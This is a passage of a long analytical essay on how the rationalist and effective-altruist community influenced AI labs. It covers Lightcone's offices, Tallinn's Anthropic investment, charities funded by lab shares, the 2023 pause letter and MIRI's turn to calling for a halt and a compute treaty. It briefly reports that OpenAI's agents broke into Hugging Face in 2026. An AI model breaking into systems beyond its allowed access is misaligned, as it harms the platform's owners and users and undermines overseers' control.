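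Another commenter thought that Lightcone's effect had been "positive and massive". They had cut their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80% to 1–10%, largely because they had come to believe that researchers could solve alignment by trial and error. Lightcone had helped many researchers who work that way. Somebody objected that alignment being easy wouldn't prove that Lightcone did good. A third participant reconstructed the argument: if alignment is easy, extra researchers achieve enough to outweigh any acceleration, but if it is very hard, they achieve little and the acceleration still does harm.

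This argument also has a gap, because if alignment is easy enough, the companies may solve it without the extra researchers. Lightcone's help would therefore matter most if the problem is moderately difficult. This optimist still supported closing the offices.

### Cowen's congratulations

The economist Tyler Cowen quoted Habryka's passage about the three laboratories in April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*. He accepted the claim but, unlike Habryka, praised these movements for it ("Kudos to them!"), writing that their influence was remarkable and deserved recognition.

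Cowen also argued that nobody can separate interest in funding AI safety from AI progress, because few people would care about safety without that progress. This is plausible, but Habryka feared the reverse effect, that concern about safety would produce progress. Cowen came closer to that fear when he pointed out that Anthropic was seeking $5 billion and intended to outdo OpenAI. He thought people should pay more attention to where everyone's reactions to each other eventually lead.

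He called the people who warn of doom "de facto the greatest accelerationists" because he thought the national security establishment "owns" catastrophic risk. He compared this to Social Security. American voters trust the Democrats more on that subject, so any mention of it helps the Democrats, even when a Republican has made a good point. He argued that talk of doomsday likewise gives more control over AI to security officials, who worry about foreign rivals and are nothing like the regulators in Brussels. He suggested that people who wanted to slow AI would do better with dull complaints about copyright and libel. His mechanism is plausible, but security officials have also restricted technologies they feared, so giving them more influence wouldn't necessarily speed up AI.

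### Lighthaven

The team had planned to move the offices to the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel that it was buying for $16.5 million with a loan from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Habryka told Filan that the team signed the purchase agreement on 8 November 2022, the day he remembered Bankman-Fried assuring people on Twitter that FTX had the money.

Habryka dropped the planned move but kept the hotel. Giving it up would have cost about $2 million in fees and expected losses, and the interest on the loan was well below the rent for comparable office space. If he kept it, he could also reopen something like the old offices within about three months, whereas a sale would be hard to reverse. He planned to host events there, see which groups had a culture he liked, and add about one regular user a month, far more slowly than the offices, which had invited 200 people in the first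 week.

Habryka was still worried in September 2023, when he talked with a colleague, kave, in *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad*. He wished he could ignore the movement and affect the world directly, but he built things for other people to use, so his effect depended on what those people did. He feared that LessWrong might become mainly a "talent funnel" to the AI companies. Kave answered that a movement consists of what its members do, and that Habryka could improve this one through his writing, his moderation and his choice of whom to recruit. Habryka agreed that these gave him some influence, but doubted they would stop the companies from hiring LessWrong's readers.

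Two weeks later, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, he announced that the hotel was open for bookings as Lighthaven. The team spent about $6 million renovating it and filled it with nooks that hold at most about eight people, to keep conversations small.

In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, Habryka said that LessWrong's ideas had clearly had a heavy influence on the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. In January 2023 he had cited this kind of influence as a reason for doubt, but now he offered it as evidence that LessWrong reached important people. He still had doubts about the wider community, writing that its harms were probably comparable in size to its benefits, with "unclear overall sign". But he argued that Lightcone had reduced those harms as well as contributing to the benefits.

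He also cited a 2020 survey in which Open Philanthropy asked people it thought were doing good work what had helped them. It estimated that LessWrong cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker later cautioned that the method was poor at detecting harm, partly because the respondents had benefited.

In early 2025 a reader asked how the team could have feared that its offices did harm and then made what looked like a grander version of them a priority. The team answered that it had never stopped believing in physical spaces, only in the community it had first built one for. It listed three differences:

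- Lighthaven charges most of its users, so people have less reason to flatter whoever hands out free space.
- It mainly hosts events and temporary programmes. Only 10–20 people, including Lightcone's own staff, work there permanently, compared with more than 100 at the old offices.
- The team chooses more carefully whom it supports, and its large events bring in people from neighbouring communities.

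Lighthaven has few permanent users, which largely addresses Habryka's worry that he was helping people indiscriminately. Charging for the space helps less, because AI companies and their admirers can afford to pay. One critic has since objected to Lighthaven hosting an event where Sam Altman spoke.

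## Second thoughts about owning shares in AI labs, 2021–2026

Jaan Tallinn, who lent Habryka's team the money for its hotel, has long funded work on the dangers of AI. He also owns shares in AI companies, and he led Anthropic's first funding round. He therefore profits when these companies succeed, unlike Open Philanthropy, whose grant to OpenAI came with a board seat but no shares. He plans to spend the profits on making AI safer, and since 2023 he has publicly discussed whether this plan works.

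### Displacing money that doesn't care

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, was still at Skype when he came across Yudkowsky's essays. In April 2026 he said on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that he had written software to put them in chronological order and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped answering. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he was a sceptic until he and Yudkowsky talked for four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. He later met Dario Amodei through MIRI. By 2023 he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, hoping to steer AI towards safety.

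He told Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care", so that a worried investor would hold shares instead of an indifferent one. He also wanted a voice in each company. In a May 2024 interview on Manifold, he said his main constraint was to avoid speeding the companies up, and that he was therefore "always like a small investor".

These aims conflict. A small investor displaces little money and has little influence over the company. An investor big enough to matter also helps the company grow, unless someone else would have supplied all the money anyway.

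His stake in DeepMind fits the description of a small investor. When a LessWrong writer described DeepMind as funded by Tallinn and Peter Thiel, Tallinn objected that this was misleading. He had missed the first round, his fund had bought shares in the second and third, and it had ended up with about 1% of the company. (He also sat on DeepMind's board, so he had more of a voice there than 1% suggests.)

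Tallinn's role in Anthropic is harder to reconcile with this. Semafor reports that he contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI, and that he went on to lead a $124 million round. A lead investor usually negotiates the terms, puts in one of the larger sums, and gives other investors some confidence. Even if Tallinn invested a modest amount himself, he played a prominent part in launching the company. He thought it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but he also said that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up.

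He turned down a seat on Anthropic's board and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. He told Manifold in 2026 that a seat would have created a conflict of interest and interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit he co-founded to reduce the risks from powerful technology. The decision was scrupulous, but he had invested to have a say in the company, and a board seat would have given him the most say.

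### "Plan A failed"

In April 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed." The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the largest AI experiments, and Anthropic and the other labs he had funded hadn't signed it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn saw a dissonance between worrying in private and avoiding any public step to address the worry.

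He thought Anthropic, which he had backed, was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited to deal with safety concerns. But the technology was dangerous, and he wasn't sure that Anthropic or anyone else should be working with it. He now wanted governments to cap the computing power that developers could use to train new models.

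So the part of Tallinn's plan that failed was mainly his attempt to influence the labs as an investor. A year later, Hsu asked him whether he had gone to Anthropic's headquarters and yelled at Amodei to stop. Tallinn said he hadn't tried because it wouldn't work. He then described displacing careless investors in the present tense, as if that were still his policy despite the failure he had announced in 2023.

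By April 2026 Tallinn had even less influence. He told Hsu that Anthropic's board had grown, so each stakeholder counted for less, and that events moved too fast for someone who didn't live nearby. Anthropic had recently delayed the release of a very capable model called Mythos. Tallinn thought this was the first serious example of a company resisting the pressure to publish everything as quickly as possible, but he had played no direct part in it. Hsu mentioned an AI system's estimate that Tallinn's stake was worth about $10 billion, but warned that this could be totally wrong. Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected the figure.

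Anthropic's structure would limit his power anyway. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to appoint a majority of the company's directors. In a discussion on LessWrong, an Anthropic employee defended the trust as meaningful oversight, while a critic thought that executives had much of the influence over appointments in practice. Early investors don't have much power on either account.

In the same 2026 interview, Tallinn said that Hassabis's plan to pause once DeepMind had a comfortable lead didn't work "once like OpenAI got created and then like Anthropic and xAI". Alexander had blamed OpenAI, but Tallinn also named Anthropic, without mentioning that he had led its first funding round. The proliferation he had worried about had happened, and by his account it had helped defeat the plan of DeepMind, which he had also backed.

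### The argument with Ellen

Remmelt Ellen, who had blamed the community's founders for its reluctance to slow AI, published a long essay about Anthropic in 2025. It focused on eight people who had worked together at OpenAI, most of them on scaling up or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3, and who later founded, led or advised Anthropic. Ellen argued that they had advanced the technology they warned about, and that three investors worried about AI, Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, had paid for them to continue.

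An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that the essay was one-sided and uncharitable and that many of its factual claims were wrong. The employee had written down in advance what would make them quit, and said they would have left and spoken out years earlier if they had agreed with Ellen.

Tallinn's reply was friendlier. He corrected a detail, noting that Bankman-Fried had bought his shares later and without voting rights. Then he raised a criticism he said he often heard, that someone afraid of AI shouldn't invest in it. He thought his critics were usually wrong to imply that AI wouldn't happen, or would happen much more slowly, without his money. But he granted that the criticism was fair if he had to treat his decision as a policy that similar investors would share. He was open to a better policy than "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", provided it took account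 of three things.

Tallinn's first argument for investing in Anthropic was that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. If he had stayed out, he thought, venture capitalists would probably have funded the company from the start, as they did several other offshoots of OpenAI. His second was that he gives more when he is richer. His third was that his giving is needed more if AI advances quickly. AI shares would also do well in that case, so owning them would bring him money when it was most useful.

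His first reason is probably right, though it was less obvious in 2021 than it looks now. When Anthropic launched, the newsletter Thoughts in Between described the launch as surprising, because people had almost come to assume that a start-up couldn't compete with DeepMind and OpenAI on general AI. Investors who believed that might have hesitated. But Ellen himself accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists around then.

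Tallinn even thought Anthropic might have got a better price from profit-seeking investors. He believed that Amodei and the other founders didn't want such investors to have a big part in their initial strategy. If so, his money may have done more to shape the company's character than to make the company possible. That would have been worth the money if the character had lasted. In 2022 Amodei still said that Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art but shouldn't race ahead of other labs or hype giant models, yet four years later it was one of the leading companies.

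Ellen agreed that the second and third reasons made sense, but he pressed Tallinn on endorsement. Investing in a company suggests approval of it and makes it socially harder to criticise later. He proposed that Tallinn publish his worries about a start-up before investing. Engineers thinking of joining would then know what to watch for, and the executives might be easier to hold to account.

Tallinn agreed that endorsement mattered. It had given him pause at the time, and he had discussed it on a call with Soares and Yudkowsky. He also thought it plausible, though unclear, that being able to point to "aligned" investors had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. But he didn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest, though he allowed that the difference might still become apparent.

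Tallinn didn't take up the suggestion of publishing his worries. He said that investors almost never ask whether a start-up might do more harm than good, and that he couldn't remember a case outside AI where they had. He had been at an event where leading technology executives talked of creating "lots of" externalities, as if the side effects of a business could only be good. Tallinn thought this attitude was the main reason venture capitalists tend to deny the risk from AI. It is also the best argument for his own policy, since he was trying to displace these investors' money.

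### An investor who declined

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on LessWrong since its early days, also had the chance to invest in Anthropic, but he refused. He didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans or its views on safety, or to take part in something he judged would increase the risk. He also wanted to protect his judgement, because he expected that owning the shares would bias what he thought and said in Anthropic's favour.

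Tallinn worries less about this. Asked in 2026 whether it was tricky to be both an investor and a campaigner, he said only a little. He also didn't find it hard to stay friendly with the people who run the labs. He explained that only the conscious part of his mind worries, while the intuitive part, which handles friendships, is "kind of clueless" about the danger. This is close to what Dai was trying to avoid, because people judge their friends largely by intuition.

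In 2026 a reader asked Dai whether he regretted his decision, arguing that the money might have grown about 350-fold and that he could have done a lot of good with it. Dai said he had no regrets, partly because he finds it hard to give money to anyone without fearing that they will do more harm than good. He had often regretted doing so in the past. He wrote that well-meaning people often make things worse, and gave Anthropic as an example.

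Dai also rarely agrees with anyone enough to trust their strategy. When MIRI was trying to build a safe AI, he thought it should be campaigning for a pause. Now that MIRI does campaign for one, he worries that it is too sure AI will be misaligned and neglects other dangers. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, people might turn against the cause while those dangers remain.

Tallinn shares more of this doubt than his policy suggests. He said in 2024 that almost every advance in safety research also helps to make AI more capable. In 2026 he told Manifold that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that it is much easier to be sure of having an effect than of having a good one. He told Ellen that the people who recommend his grants keep returning to the same problem. Tallinn still gives, while Dai mostly doesn't, and someone who thinks the average safety grant achieves nothing has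 no reason to want a billion dollars to fund more of them.

### Does one investor decide for others?

Tallinn's concession to Ellen relies on functional decision theory (FDT). In ordinary decision theory, you choose the act with the best consequences, holding everyone else's choices fixed. In FDT, you choose as if you were setting the output of your way of reasoning everywhere it is used. Suppose you and an exact copy of yourself must each decide, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate. Your choice can't cause the copy's, but the two will match, so under FDT you should cooperate.

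On this view, if several rich people who fear AI are reasoning in similar ways, Tallinn should ask what happens when all of them buy shares. He noted that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute followed roughly the same policy as he did. He said he was using the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies for people like himself rather than about single acts.

Tallinn had taken Dai's refusal as an example of this reasoning, but Dai said it wasn't. Although Dai invented updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, he thought the theory wasn't ready to guide practical choices, and he relied on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He suspected that even if somebody worked out how FDT applies to humans, each person would be choosing for almost nobody else, perhaps only for their own copies in other universes. Even investors who seem alike could reach different decisions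 because they differ in how much risk they accept, in their ethics, in their views on AI safety or in what they expect other people to do.

Other participants took this further. One argued that functional decision theory (FDT) can only link the decisions of people who use it. On this view, someone who cooperates because of FDT would have refused without it, and everyone who has never heard of it will go on refusing. Another thought FDT should have a graded version, in which partly similar people count to some degree.

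For investors, the question may matter less than this suggests, because they can influence each other by ordinary means. According to Ellen, Holden Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. If Tallinn had publicly refused and explained why, other worried investors and some engineers might have followed him. Ellen's real complaint was that the community didn't coordinate in this way. He thought it should have agreed not to help another AGI company get started, even if that meant alienating the founders and losing both influence over Anthropic and the returns.

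### An invented sum

Some made-up numbers show where Tallinn, Dai and Ellen part ways. Count everything in millions of dollars' worth of safety grants that work as intended. An investor puts in *I*. Venture capitalists would have supplied a share *r* of it anyway, and each dollar that is new to the company does harm that *k* dollars of good grants could undo. The endorsement does harm *E*. Later the investor donates *D* from the proceeds. The money arrives in time to matter with probability *q*, and each donated dollar does *v* as much good as it was meant to. The investment is worth

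*q* × *v* × *D* − *k* × (1 − *r*) × *I* − *E*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an investor puts in $10 million. Others would have supplied 90% of it, so only $1 million is new money. Let *k* be 20 and let the harm from endorsement be $30 million. The shares grow a hundredfold and the investor donates half of the proceeds, $500 million, which has a 60% chance of arriving in time. The average donated dollar does a fifth of the good intended.

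| What changes | New money | Endorsement | Donations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 | −30 | +60 | +10 |
| Others would have supplied all of it | 0 | −30 | +60 | +30 |
| Others would have supplied only half | −100 | −30 | +60 | −70 |
| Donations do as much harm as good | −20 | −30 | 0 | −50 |
| The chance of being in time is 30% | −20 | −30 | +30 | −20 |

Tallinn's view is close to the second row, and Dai's to the fourth. Tallinn himself acknowledged the problem in the last row. His Anthropic shares were hard to sell, and he told Ellen that his policy doesn't work too well if powerful AI arrives very soon. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he does about half of his giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Even the 2024 total is far less than a paper fortune in the billions would allow.

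Now suppose that five such investors each put in $10 million. Venture capitalists could easily replace any one investor's money, but might replace only 60% of the total if all five stayed out. Then $20 million of the $50 million is new and does 400 units of harm. The five endorsements do another 150, and the donations do 300 of good, for a total of −250. Yet each investor's decision to invest still does a net good of 10 if the other four invest regardless. Tallinn was worried about this situation when he brought up decision theory. If venture capitalists would have replaced 90% of the full $50 million, the group's total is +50, and the individual and group results no longer conflict. He could therefore accept the argument about policies and still invest, as long as he was right that Anthropic could have raised its money elsewhere.

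Ellen's further objection concerned *v*. He thought Tallinn's grant priorities were too soft on the companies. The priorities included certifying data centres, a speed limit on AI development and a global off-switch, and he expected the labs to go along with these measures and then undermine them. He would rather have funded local coalitions to block the building of data centres. Tallinn thanked him and passed the criticism to the people who were updating the list.

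### What Moskovitz did with his shares

Dustin Moskovitz invested in the same $124 million round. Forbes reported in November 2025 that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved their Anthropic shares, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle early that year. Tuna said they did so to put any "significant financial return back into philanthropy" and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

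After the transfer, the couple no longer gain personally if Anthropic does well, which answers the simplest accusation against them. They didn't depend heavily on the shares anyway. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) puts their giving at more than $600 million in 2025 and more than $4 billion in total, nearly all of it from Facebook money.

Moving the shares could not remove the personal connections. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, which his wife helped to start. One critic on LessWrong thought that friendships of this sort often distort judgement more than money does.

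Neither Moskovitz nor Tuna seems to have called the investment a mistake. Bankman-Fried's stake was the largest of the three that Ellen named. Fortune (2025) reports that FTX's Anthropic shares, which had cost $500 million, sold for $884 million in 2024, and that the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers. That was the right use for the money, but it meant that none of the proceeds from the biggest early investment in Anthropic by someone from the movement went to safety work.

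### Charities that live on Anthropic's shares

By late 2025 the argument had spread from a few early investors to Anthropic's staff, many of whom belong to effective altruist circles. That December, the essayist jenn (2025) repeated a rumour in *The funding conversation we left unfinished* that the company might go public in 2026, which would let employees sell their shares.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that all seven Anthropic founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Investors then valued the company at $380 billion, and each founder held roughly 1.8% of it, so the pledges were worth about $38 billion in total. By June, when Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a public offering, the valuation was $965 billion. If the founders still held the same percentage of the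 company, their pledges had grown to about $97 billion. The founders may not keep their pledges, and the share price may fall before they can sell.

Much of this money could go to the groups that check whether Anthropic is behaving safely. The company's safety policy, revised in February 2026, recommends that outside bodies review the claims AI companies make about safety, and requires that reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

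Critics expect shares in AI labs to influence people in subtler ways than bribery. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from the industry would hesitate "to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities whose work suits their employers. Another thought that the movement now had a conflict of interest, because its members believed their allies held billions of dollars in one company. They might go easy on Anthropic, be too hard on OpenAI, or shade their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour, without anyone asking them to. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, went further and accused Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, of refusing to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests.

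Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rejects the general charge. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he says in Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). He says Coefficient has no personal stake in the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and basically no idea how much Anthropic's staff will give it. Elmore's accusation is hard to test, because a funder might also reject a protest group because it thinks protests don't work. But most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Facebook, so if it has been too kind to Anthropic, the company's shares aren't the most likely reason.

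METR, a charity that tests what AI models can do, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major decisions about risk, and that it has turned donations down. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of the technology, accepts money from the large labs. MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from the labs' employees. Transformer has its own interest here, which it discloses, because Coefficient is its main funder.

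TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raised a different problem in September 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face that July, and OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Coefficient's money came from Facebook shares, but TNW expects much of the future funding to come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. If those shares collapse, there would be less money for checking AI at a time when the case for doing so was stronger.

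This reverses Tallinn's third reason for owning AI shares, which is that they pay out when progress is fast and his grants are most needed. Whether he or TNW is right depends on why the shares fall. If AI disappoints, there is less to check, and the lost budget matters less. But shares could also crash after a serious accident, or because competition destroys the labs' profits while their models keep improving, and then safety groups would lose the money when they needed it most.

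A LessWrong writer found another weakness in Tallinn's reasoning. Many donors who care about AI risk hold Anthropic shares, so if the company does well, they will all be rich at the same time. Charities will take up the best opportunities first, so an extra dollar will then do less good. The writer thought these donors should hold much less Anthropic stock and could get better returns elsewhere, for example by borrowing to buy shares in chip makers. A commenter replied that this seemed much worse for the world than keeping the Anthropic shares.

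Another commenter doubted that buying publicly traded AI shares did much to speed AI up, and was more worried that owners would have a reason to root for a boom and play down the risk. Dai had refused Anthropic's shares partly for that reason. A broad index fund would mostly remove the temptation and make the charities' budgets depend less on one company, but donors would give up most of the extra money that Tallinn hopes to have if AI advances quickly.

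## The turn to calling for a halt, 2023–2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that Anthropic declined to sign. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Like Katja Grace three months earlier, the letter cited human cloning and the genetic modification of people as technologies that society had already held back. Its demands were modest compared with those Yudkowsky made a week later.

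The letter had 27,565 signatories by 5 May, including Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk, three DeepMind researchers, and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Nate Soares signed as MIRI's executive director, but Yudkowsky did not sign. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that it wasn't asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already for sale.

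### Sixty times as long

Yudkowsky (2023) explained in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March, why he had not signed the letter calling for a six-month moratorium. He thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little, although he wrote that the moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed.

His main argument was that the proposed six-month pause was too short. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, or thirty years. He also argued that researchers couldn't learn from a failed attempt, because it would kill them.

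He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as training methods improved. He might have exempted AI trained only for biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

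Yudkowsky had also become slightly more hopeful about the public. Friends had told him that people outside the industry tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then" when they first heard about the danger. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because he thought it saner than any reaction he had got from the industry in twenty years. In 2021 he had still dismissed the idea of making AI research embarrassing.

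### Airstrikes

The essay reached a White House press briefing within days. Effective altruists discussed long extracts from it on their forum, under the post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, and argued most about the airstrikes. One commenter thought the community should now heed its own warnings about crazy-sounding acts that a quick calculation seems to justify. The commenter also objected to calling the airstrikes treaty enforcement, since Yudkowsky would bomb countries that had never signed a treaty.

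Defenders answered that states might eventually use force against a country that stayed outside the Biological Weapons Convention and openly made such weapons. They said diplomacy and sanctions would come first, and a small country facing united great powers would probably give in. Another reader recalled that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, and neither attack had led to war. Someone replied that in both cases a nuclear power had struck a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia.

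One critic accepted that the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, was almost certain of doom, but put the risk below 20% and called the plan "absolutely insane" at that level.

The estimate of doom doesn't settle this by itself. Let *d* be the chance that AI kills everyone if nobody intervenes, and *r* the fraction of that danger that a credible threat of force would remove. Let *w* be the chance of nuclear war that the threat adds, and *b* the badness of such a war as a fraction of the badness of extinction. The threat is worth making if

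*d* × *r* > *w* × *b*.

The table gives the highest added risk of nuclear war that would be worth accepting, assuming such a war would be 30% as bad as extinction. The 30% is an invented figure.

| Chance of extinction from AI | If the threat removes half the danger | If it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Any risk | 33% |
| 20% | 33% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

At 20%, a threat that worked well would justify a one in three chance of nuclear war. So the critic also has to believe that the threat would fail, or that carrying it out would make war very likely. The critic believed something like this about China, whose government regards AI as a central goal and whose people mostly don't see the danger. So the disagreement is largely about whether China could come to share Yudkowsky's fear, and he had no more evidence about that than his critic did.

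Other readers worried that the essay would drive people away, especially people sympathetic to alignment who still wanted to use AI to improve the world. One reader tested this by sending it to four friends with no connection to the movement. One friend didn't understand why an AI would want to kill everyone but thought that, if experts feared it, drastically slowing down made sense. Another found the essay overwrought and saw gaps in the argument, but agreed that safeguards were needed. The sample was tiny, and thoughtful people may be unusually patient with something a friend asks them to read.

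Another worry was that if a few years passed without disaster, people would decide the doomsayers had overreacted and take the next warning less seriously. So far this hasn't happened. American politicians were far more receptive to the warning in 2026 than in 2023.

### MIRI changes its work

The response to Yudkowsky helped change what his institute, MIRI, did. His TIME essay had been the magazine's most visited page for a week, and his February interview on Bankless had also been received better than MIRI expected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, had begun to warn about extinction. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that the risk deserved global priority. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive that October, attended a Senate forum on AI that the majority leader opened by asking everyone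 present for their probability of doom.

Bourgon published a new mission and strategy for MIRI in January 2024, which put public communication and policy ahead of research. MIRI wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it made the change because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI for a very long time.

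The second reason was that every other plan Bourgon knew of looked worse, though he still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity. GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI, though one of them expected it to take 52.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. In a dissent printed with the strategy, one person supported a short campaign but thought MIRI's strength in the longer run was research. The dissenter also thought that solid technical arguments aimed at government scientists and the people who run laboratories were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public, and that substantial regulation was unlikely within three years. One reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

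In May 2024 MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, wrote that MIRI now aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. "We do not want to shift the Overton window," she wrote, referring to the range of policies that respectable people are willing to discuss, "we want to shatter it." She thought that politicians would weaken any ordinary bill into a useless compromise, and would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their own children.

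Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. She replied that plenty of other organisations already did that, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She also thought audiences could tell when someone was managing them, and that only the full message would justify so large a demand. MIRI accepted that some people would stop inviting it to meetings. A few years earlier, it had kept its research secret for fear of what others might do with it.

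As a fallback, Duleba asked governments and laboratories to build an "off-switch", meaning the laws, chip monitoring and agreed procedures that would let governments stop dangerous development quickly if they later decided to. MIRI would leave protests and frightening demonstrations of AI to others. It also hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, because his limited time and energy were already restricting what it could do.

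MIRI was still a small operation. By its own account, its communications team consisted of Duleba and one colleague at the start of 2024. That December, MIRI (2024) reported about $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, and postponed its planned fundraiser. It didn't know whether the donors who had funded its alignment research would fund a political campaign.

### Correction or atonement?

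Bourgon presented the turn as the latest in a series of corrections. He recalled that Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then concluded that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It later built a community of people concerned about existential risk, then pursued mathematical research, and then the engineering programme that failed. Bourgon thought MIRI should drop any belief or strategy that turned out to be mistaken.

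MIRI admitted errors, including a very large one at its founding. It also said in its December 2024 update that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". But it did not say in either document that its warnings might have helped to start the companies it now wanted governments to stop. Bourgon listed building the rationalist community as one of MIRI's past priorities and expressed no regret about it. In December MIRI recommended itself to donors by citing "a track record of getting these ideas out into the world", which was much the same thing Altman had credited Yudkowsky with in 2023.

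The turn therefore looks like a response to events and shows no sign of atonement. MIRI changed its methods because one had failed and another had started to look possible. That is a good reason to change course, with or without an apology. But someone who believed that earlier warnings had backfired would want to know why louder ones wouldn't. In 2015 Altman considered the danger of AI and concluded that someone other than Google should build it first. A politician could hear the same warning and conclude that America must build it before China. Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that talk of doom hands control of AI to national security officials, and MIRI specifically hoped to persuade policy advisers with a background in national security.

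Unlike its earlier message, MIRI's new one includes a demand that no frontier laboratory exist. The founders of OpenAI could see themselves as acting on Yudkowsky's concerns, but nobody could build such a laboratory in response to this demand.

Wei Dai, who had wanted MIRI to push for a pause all along, thought it had corrected course late. It is hard to say what an earlier campaign would have achieved. MIRI's own explanation implies that few people would have listened before ChatGPT. But there would also have been far less to stop. In 2010 DeepMind was a start-up, and no government was yet counting on AI for growth or military power. An early campaign would at least have made it harder for OpenAI's founders to see their lab as an answer to the warnings.

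### A ceiling on computing

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", published in September 2025. They argued that nobody can reliably give an AI the goals they intend with anything like present methods. A superintelligence, meaning an AI better than the best humans at every mental task, would therefore pursue its own ends, no matter who built it. They proposed making it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous. They would also ban publishing research on more powerful and efficient AI methods.

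Two months later MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty, "An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence". It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations and require supervision for training that used between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but no one could legally train another like GPT-4, which by outside estimates took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the limit.

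Inspectors would check this by following the chips. Very few companies can make them, and a large cluster needs a building and a lot of electricity. Each country would have to find its chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, into a facility that inspectors could monitor. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If sixteen of them run at 40% of that speed, reaching the ceiling takes

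10^24 ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

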